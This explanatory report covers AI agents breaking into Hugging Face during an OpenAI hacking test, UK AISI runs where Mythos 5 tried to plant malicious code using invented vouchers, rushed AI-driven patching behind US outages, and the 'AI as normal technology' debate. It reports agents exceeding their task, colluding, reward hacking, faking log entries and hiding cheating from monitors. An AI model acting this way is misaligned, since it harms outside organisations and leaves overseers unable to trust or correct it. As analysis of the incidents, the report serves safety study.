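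The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data along with credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the break-in was closer to a deviation than to bounded loss of control, because the harm was modest and one company's security staff could end it, though they had to rebuild servers and replace credentials to do so.

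### What the investigators found

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on the control of AI systems, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In the analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board in less than a week, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

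Most of the agents broke into Hugging Face hoping to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong route, so they started several large projects to fool it. In fact OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

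The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

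The agents did more than share tips. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of them in turn. Agents agreed on ways to claim a task, ask others to wait and veto a plan. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the others something about the scorer, occasionally after other agents pressed them to. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work could continue after the first agent stopped.

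Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of those carried on. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking Hugging Face. A few refused to take part. One agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

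About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had arranged for something else to happen. The ones investigators found were small trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. However, the entries were in the same records that people later used to investigate.

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and saw unredacted transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, which is good evidence that the data were nearly complete. Their account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it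 had misled them. OpenAI also set the period they investigated, which ended on 13 July, before the intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

### Anthropic's models and the British tests

Anthropic had also reported incidents. On 4 August, two independent testers reported further cases from July in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models had tried to compromise outside systems and had sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

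The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, was one of the testers. It had been comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking. Staff ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, with the developers' safety filters for hacking switched off and internet access deliberately left open so that agents could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%).

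The average combines very different rates for different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would usually behave this way, because the runs were not independent. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on the software-sharing site GitHub. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

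That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged them. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

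UK AISI later examined this kind of attack in simulations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Whether the agents or the tests were at fault

These incidents could mean that the agents have dangerous tendencies, since they worked together to pursue a goal against instructions and went unnoticed for too long. They could also mean mainly that the tests were badly designed, since staff had set some impossible tasks and removed the usual protections, and the agents did limited damage and were only trying to get a good score.

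The training history of OpenAI's internal model suggests that the tests alone were not to blame. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, possibly because OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams and they kept doing so on tasks they were supposed to do alone. The agents already had these tendencies when the July test began.

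OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or did not act on, and Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. But slow detection is evidence about OpenAI's supervision, and we can infer little from it about what the agents would do under better supervision.

The impossible tasks explain much of the agents' behaviour, but not all of it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. In the UK tests, a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. In other runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

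Unclear instructions are a better excuse for the British agents than for OpenAI's. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to exploit only the intended weakness, and they spent days trying to get round that rule. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, in which the institute accepts that clearer instructions might have helped. It also cites signs that the models recognised the real GitHub. UK AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the models knew their actions were real.

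The best argument for blaming the tests is that OpenAI ran them without the instructions, filters and monitoring that it uses in its public products. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

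These results probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July. OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it was testing the monitors on a case they had been adjusted to catch. Chains of thought may also reveal less in other cases. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought.

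There is also no evidence that any agent wanted power for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the break-in revealed nothing useful about its task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". Like a genie that grants a wish in a disastrous way, an agent can do harm without having goals of its own.

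Still, agents' lack of lasting aims is less reassuring when they work as a group than when one works alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, and many tried to get access and tools that the group might use later. Projects continued after the agents that started them had stopped. In that limited sense, the group's aims outlasted its members, even if those aims all came from wanting to pass a test.

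### The "halfway to takeover" remark

Tristan Harris gave a much more alarming account. According to The Indian Express, he told NBC in September that an author of the incident report had described the event as roughly halfway to a full AI takeover. The findings that Wijk and colleagues published contain no such estimate. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which such an estimate would need to take into account.

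Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, made the remark in a commentary that she published the same week and described as her own view. She compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. She wrote that, relative to that starting point, the July incident felt more than halfway to a takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She was describing how far behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness, and did not mean that a takeover had a 50% chance of happening or had nearly happened in July.

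Cotra's scenario requires several further steps. Agents would have to establish a hidden presence inside a company, interfere with the systems meant to find them, and draw newer models into the group while people gave them more and more of the work. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but that forecast doesn't cover the later steps. She also wrote that the July agents had made little effort to hide from people. One of the report's authors had said something close to what Harris claimed, but Harris made a personal judgement sound like a finding of the investigation.

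### What to expect in ordinary use

Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a software update by Friday, and the agent lacks a permission it needs. If the agents' own tendencies caused the July incidents, some agents will look for an employee's password and use it, and this will become more common as companies give agents longer tasks and wider access. If the test conditions were mainly responsible, an agent with clear instructions and the usual safeguards will nearly always ask for permission or report that it is stuck.

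So far there is more evidence of serious misbehaviour in tests than in everyday work. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The gym-booking assistant in Australia did misbehave during an ordinary errand, though much less seriously. Its user had not asked it to remove anyone else from the waiting list.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic settings. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get round controls while browsing or doing office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. UK AISI's simulations suggested the opposite. These results don't necessarily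 conflict, because a model can be more careful at routine work and still go further than its predecessor in other situations.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety documents, argues against drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks. OpenAI concedes much of this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. Good behaviour in ordinary use also offers little protection against failures inside laboratories, where staff test the newest models with fewer safeguards and where the July incidents happened.

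Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same model on the same tasks and changing one condition at a time, such as whether the task is solvable, whether the instructions are vague or include explicit prohibitions, and whether the normal safeguards are in place. If attacks disappeared whenever the task was solvable and the rules were clear, the tests would be mostly to blame. If some attacks continued, the agents' tendencies would matter even in well-designed tests. A large reduction would not settle the matter, because if safeguards cut attacks from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a company that ran a million similar tasks would still see about a thousand attacks.

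Tests of this kind would show when the behaviour occurs, but not what caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outsiders to examine, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

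## The US computer outages of November 2026

From 12 to 17 November 2026, computer failures at six large American organisations stopped email, grounded flights, delayed bank payments and took a classified intelligence network offline. Some people suspected a cyberattack, or AI agents acting without authorisation as they had at Hugging Face, but none of the six organisations has reported either. Many security specialists suggest a less direct link to AI, in which models now find so many software weaknesses that staff are repairing old systems in a hurry and sometimes breaking them. There is good evidence that this happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), some evidence for JPMorgan Chase, and little or none for the other four.

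### What failed, and the stated causes

Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* lists most of the failures by date, and Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) adds Apple's. The causes below are the ones the organisations themselves gave.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services, for nearly 24 hours | A defect in a network fix from July, combined with heavier traffic and reduced capacity |
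| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar feeds and radio links, which led to a nationwide halt to take-offs | A flood of data after work on a new router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Applications that flight crews use | None, beyond "no indication" of a cybersecurity problem |
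| 17 November | NSA | Its classified internal network | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |

According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, Microsoft's outage began with a fix that the company started installing in July on gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services such as Outlook. The fix worked for months, but it had a defect that made servers freeze under certain loads. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved Teams traffic onto the same gateway. An unrelated problem had also put nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, leaving each remaining server with about 16% more work. When some servers froze, their traffic went to the others, which froze too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft's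 load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines, where it was less severe.

The FAA's failure began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. The FAA's network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable and disrupted 17 of the country's 22 main control centres for en-route flights. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them because of the halt, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The old routers dated from 2001, and the FAA said they should have been replaced in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

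On 30 November, L3Harris blamed the FAA outage on an incompatibility between two types of router, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). The company did not explain why one router caused so much trouble when 68 of the same model were already running. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that the technician did not know that the site's main fibre-optic line was faulty. Cisco, which made the older routers, found that L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network and had been slow to notice the instability. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. None of these explanations involves AI or a security repair, and a router upgrade by L3Harris's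 predecessor disrupted air traffic in much the same way in 2009.

### How AI could cause outages by finding flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the software that fixes the flaw. Large organisations traditionally tested a patch for weeks on copies of their systems before installing it, because a change in one program can stop another from working.

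Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the change to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Google's security researchers warned on 16 November that attackers now use AI to do this without human involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate an attack on a new flaw, and another month or two for criminals to get ready-made tools for it. He says this now takes hours or days.

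Daniel describes a trade-off between a 1% chance that a patch will break something and the risk of an attack that costs $50 million. Suppose the breakage would cost $2 million and testing would prevent it. Skipping the tests then has an expected cost of $20,000. If waiting for the tests raises the chance of the attack by more than 0.04 percentage points, the company does better to install the patch at once. This calculation leaves out the losses of customers and other businesses, so each company could make a sensible choice for itself while the public suffers more outages.

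Old systems are especially likely to break. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November*, a German trade report, says that Microsoft's November update for Windows 11 also made the system stricter about the format of signed scripts, small programs that automate routine jobs. Staff may have to save and sign older scripts again. If a company forgot about one, a nightly file transfer might not run.

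### What AI can already find

The best example of AI finding dangerous flaws comes from PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine PHP's code and found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. A few weeks later the firm Wiz independently found the same flaws with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firms told PHP's developers privately, but details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned repair, and governments in several countries took websites offline as a precaution (Korea Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, 2026).

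The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, admitted that people had known about these flaws since at least 2024. The volunteers who maintain PHP had considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, but progress stalled because nobody could see a practical way to attack. The foundation also blamed the delay partly on its security team's lack of resources. According to Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), AI agents then helped to show how an attacker could exploit the flaws. The gap between finding and repairing flaws therefore existed before these models, but AI made the repairs urgent.

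Attackers also have access to capable AI. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available system of AI agents, to automate break-ins since at least August. Daniel cautions that AI tools also report many flaws that are not real, or that affect software nobody can reach from the internet. Staff must spend time separating these from the dangerous ones.

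### How many more repairs there are

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth because November 2025 was a quiet month. ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese report, lists 63 fixes for November 2025 and 1,235 for November 2026. Microsoft averaged about 101 fixes a month over the first eleven months of 2025, so the November 2026 total was roughly 12 times that of a typical month. The increase is recent. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in January and February 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and its monthly total did not pass 300 until July.

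Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a lower figure for November, 1,093. This count probably leaves out the Edge browser, since the difference of 142 matches the number of Edge flaws that ITHome lists. Microsoft says AI helped it find and fix so many flaws. The company has an interest in promoting AI, but the sudden rise in the middle of the year is hard to explain otherwise.

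Most flaws never lead to a known attack. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 flaws published across the industry in 2026, of which attackers had exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had added only 217 to its stricter list of exploited flaws by mid-November. An organisation could leave most flaws for later if it knew which ones attackers would use. But it can misjudge this, as the two years of inaction on PHP showed.

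Installing more repairs could cause more outages even if each repair is very safe. Suppose, for illustration, that every repair has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. An organisation that installs 60 repairs has about a 6% chance of at least one outage (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). With 1,200 repairs, the chance is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If less testing doubled the risk of each repair to 0.2%, the chance with 1,200 repairs would be about 91%.

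Nobody has measured the 0.1%, and the real relationship is less steep because no organisation uses every Microsoft product, and Microsoft combines many repairs into one package. A customer therefore does not make 1,200 separate changes. But Microsoft is only one supplier. Forlini (2026), in *AI is driving a wave of system patches*, reports Bank of America's disclosure in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

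The surge may be temporary. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. Daniel hopes that developers will use the same tools to check new software before release. Both outcomes depend on repairs keeping up with discoveries, and on better models not finding more flaws in code that seemed clean.

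### Which outages the theory explains

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox Business on 17 November that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart as expected, and that "That is what has happened at the NSA today." CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* confirmed the link through several unnamed sources. The NSA referred to scheduled maintenance, which is vaguer but compatible with this explanation. AI had helped to show that the PHP flaws were dangerous, so it contributed indirectly to this outage.

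The evidence linking the bank outages to rushed repairs comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Washington Sun cited three people familiar with private conversations in which the NSA and Wall Street executives told members of Congress that rushed repairs for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that The Next Web had not verified the report, and Reuters could not verify it either. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the banking outages.

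JPMorgan has said only that the cause was a bug. An FBI official traced it to a software release from earlier that day, but a release can contain a security fix, a new feature or both. Reports of outages at several banks also made the problem look more widespread than it was. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* quotes a Chase spokesperson as saying that other banks' payments slowed only when they involved Chase. The federal bank regulator has called the failure isolated but plans a thorough review, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). If the review found that the release was an urgent security patch, the case for the theory would be much stronger.

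Microsoft's outage fits less well, because its July fix had run worldwide for more than three months and so was not a hurried repair that failed on installation. Microsoft has not said what the fix was for, according to an Associated Press report carried by Head Topics, *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*. International Business Times UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) links the defect to an earlier increase in network capacity, which would be unrelated to security. Apple and United have published too little for anyone to judge whether their outages fit.

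Several people doubted that the failures were a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs the software company Guardrail Technologies, called that "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Whether he is right depends on how often failures of this size normally happen. If they occurred independently about once a week across all large organisations, a week with six or more would come about once in 32 years, but if they occurred twice a week, it would come roughly once every 14 months. Nobody has a reliable count, and reporters who had just covered two big outages were more likely to notice smaller ones, such as United's, which delayed only about 150 flights.

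Outages also came in clusters before the surge in patches. *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025) described failures at Amazon, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare within a month. In that article, Angelique Medina of Cisco said that the number of outages had stayed steady, but more websites had come to depend on the same few providers. Faulty security updates can also happen without AI. In 2024 an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, probably after inadequate checks, according to Siddiqui in *CrowdStrike update that caused global outage likely skipped checks, experts say*.

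### What officials understood

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave one of the first official explanations. "I believe that it's the SI," he told Fox News on 16 November. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Mullin was repeating the theory of a technology industry contact he would not name, according to *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The contact thought that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. In the same interview, Mullin said that he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack and that the incidents were "all individually unrelated".

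A Fortune headline used the phrase "rogue AI", but Mullin did not claim that a superhuman machine had attacked the country. His contact's theory resembled the patching explanation, since both involve changes that arrive faster than old systems can handle. But no organisation has reported that self-repairing programs caused its outage. CISA, part of Mullin's department, had joined the FBI and NSA in an urgent warning about PHP on 21 October. Mullin could have described this known source of pressure on national television, but he repeated an acquaintance's guess instead.

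Clayton's explanation the next day was more specific and better supported, though he said the PHP alert was issued "about 10 days ago" when it was nearly four weeks old. On 18 November he told a House committee there was no sign that the outages were related. This is consistent with what he had said about the NSA, because separate organisations can each break their own systems while responding to the same pressure, without a common attacker or faulty component. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called the incidents unrelated and acknowledged that patching was causing some short-term disruption.

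Other statements claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed. President Trump told reporters, "It's fine." Marcus Rogers, director of a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how companies that did not know the cause of a failure could already be sure it was not an attack. An organisation can sometimes rule out an attack early by tracing the fault to a change it made itself, as the FBI official did for JPMorgan. Duffy had less evidence when he ruled out any role for the FAA's new AI tool. Four days after the flights stopped, he said his department still lacked clarity about the root cause.

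## The argument that AI is a normal technology

If rushed repairs did cause some of the November outages, AI was changing those organisations' work faster than they could adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such slow adaptation will also spread AI's larger effects over decades. They are now expanding the essay into a book.

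Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that they are not AI sceptics and that existential threats are a valid worry. They reject the idea that AI resembles a separate species that might soon outgrow human control. They present their view as the middle of the range of likely futures but give no probabilities. They also leave out military AI, which is a large gap in an argument about catastrophe.

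### Why use lags behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: AI methods are invented, companies build products with them, people decide to use those products, and organisations make changes to benefit from them. In a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually each person might have software tailored to them.

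Each stage takes time, and the last can take longest. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them.

Building products can also be slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but a crash can kill someone, so developers have had to expand their tests cautiously for more than two decades. Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still cost money, and much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down anywhere a model could learn it.

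Test results can therefore improve much faster than the economy changes. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards a good memory for law, but preparing a legal filing takes judgement about strategy, and reasonable lawyers disagree about the right answer. This view doesn't depend on models improving more slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who came round to it because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the argument.

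### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, about six percentage points a year, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. Growth may speed up, since new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar. But the figure is a poor guide to how much firms use AI, because a company where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised every department.

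Large companies are adopting AI faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own reports to a firm that sells advice on AI, and managers may not know how much of a year's profit came from AI. The 37% could also be gaining more than before. Still, if agents quickly made companies more profitable, the share reporting some benefit should have risen as more companies used them.

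Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software, where AI is strongest. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The extra code may be waiting for people to review and test it, or much of it may not be worth releasing.

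The wider economy also looks fairly ordinary so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not safety. Thompson points to average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

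This evidence supports the claim that economic effects arrive slowly, but it can't show how large they will eventually be. Early figures for a technology like electricity would look similar to those for one that never amounts to much. The evidence also has little bearing on safety, for which Narayanan and Kapoor have a different argument.

### Control from outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment has limited value against misuse, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a fraudster planning to steal an employee's password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a friendly email. A marketer could ask for the same things. The model could avoid helping the fraudster only by refusing such requests from everyone, which would make it useless to honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings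 and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI systems that misbehave on their own. If an agent that books business travel has a payment card with a $500 limit, it can't spend $50,000, whatever its goals. This is an example of "least privilege", the security principle that each user or program should get only the access its task needs. Other safeguards include automatic cut-offs, outside audits, and systems that let people undo an agent's actions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because people who have to do that tend to approve everything without looking.

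They expect companies to adopt such safeguards partly because unsafe products fail commercially. Cruise, a self-driving car company, took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind after losing its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did. An agent's break-in at another company may be as easy to trace as a crash, but only if somebody notices it and the records are intact.

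For this approach to keep working, people using AI tools must remain roughly a match for AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will. They argue that superhuman speed is decisive in chess but matters in few real tasks, and that in many others people already perform close to the best possible, because the outcomes are partly random. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

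The prediction about persuasion already looks weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because the 2025 essay had already discounted donation experiments on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly. Talking someone into giving away a password would be a better test. But the essay also suggested that human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible, which is hard to reconcile with the new result.

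Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever gain much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control of a factory. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would be harder to catch. They accept that models sometimes deceive, but regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Their argument relies on small trials to expose a bad system before it gets larger responsibilities, so Häggström's worry about models that recognise tests applies directly to it.

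### Resilience or restriction

For the same reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on who can have powerful AI. Resilience means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. In the 2025 essay, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also mean that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.

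Their May 2026 essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. Since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, they think restrictions can delay the spread of AI by a few months at most. They would accept some measures that make good use of that delay, such as testing models before release so that defenders can prepare. They prefer to spend money on protecting schools, hospitals and power grids, paying people who report software flaws, and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

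They can point to a precedent in the early years of the internet, when computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline. Companies responded by building better browsers and operating systems, testing their software automatically and improving how they repaired it. Governments didn't respond by restricting computers. The authors concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that the same could happen with AI.

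Slow adoption offers much less protection against cyberattacks than against job losses. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system, because it has to train staff, satisfy regulators and connect old records. A criminal attacking that hospital needs only a capable model and one unrepaired flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption can even increase the danger if attackers get the new tools long before a small hospital's defenders do.

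Resilience also costs money that somebody has to decide to spend. The volunteers who maintained PHP knew about its flaws for two years without fixing them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has been slow to act even on proposals that both sides support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. Thompson thinks AI's risks may justify such extraordinary steps, because new abilities can surprise even its developers. The disagreement is partly about how much ordinary government can achieve in the time available.

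The two approaches can also conflict. Making powerful models freely available helps defenders and reduces the power of the largest companies, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend open release for now, and say governments should be ready to change course.

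### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published on 14 September, they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing rather than in widespread use. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, because its abilities are uneven.

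Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. Their position falls between that of many security specialists, who saw a company that had neglected ordinary precautions, and that of many people in AI safety, who saw a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents become more capable. They want more research on control, tools that make existing methods easy to use, standards for how companies organise their safety work, and clear legal liability for companies for what their agents do.

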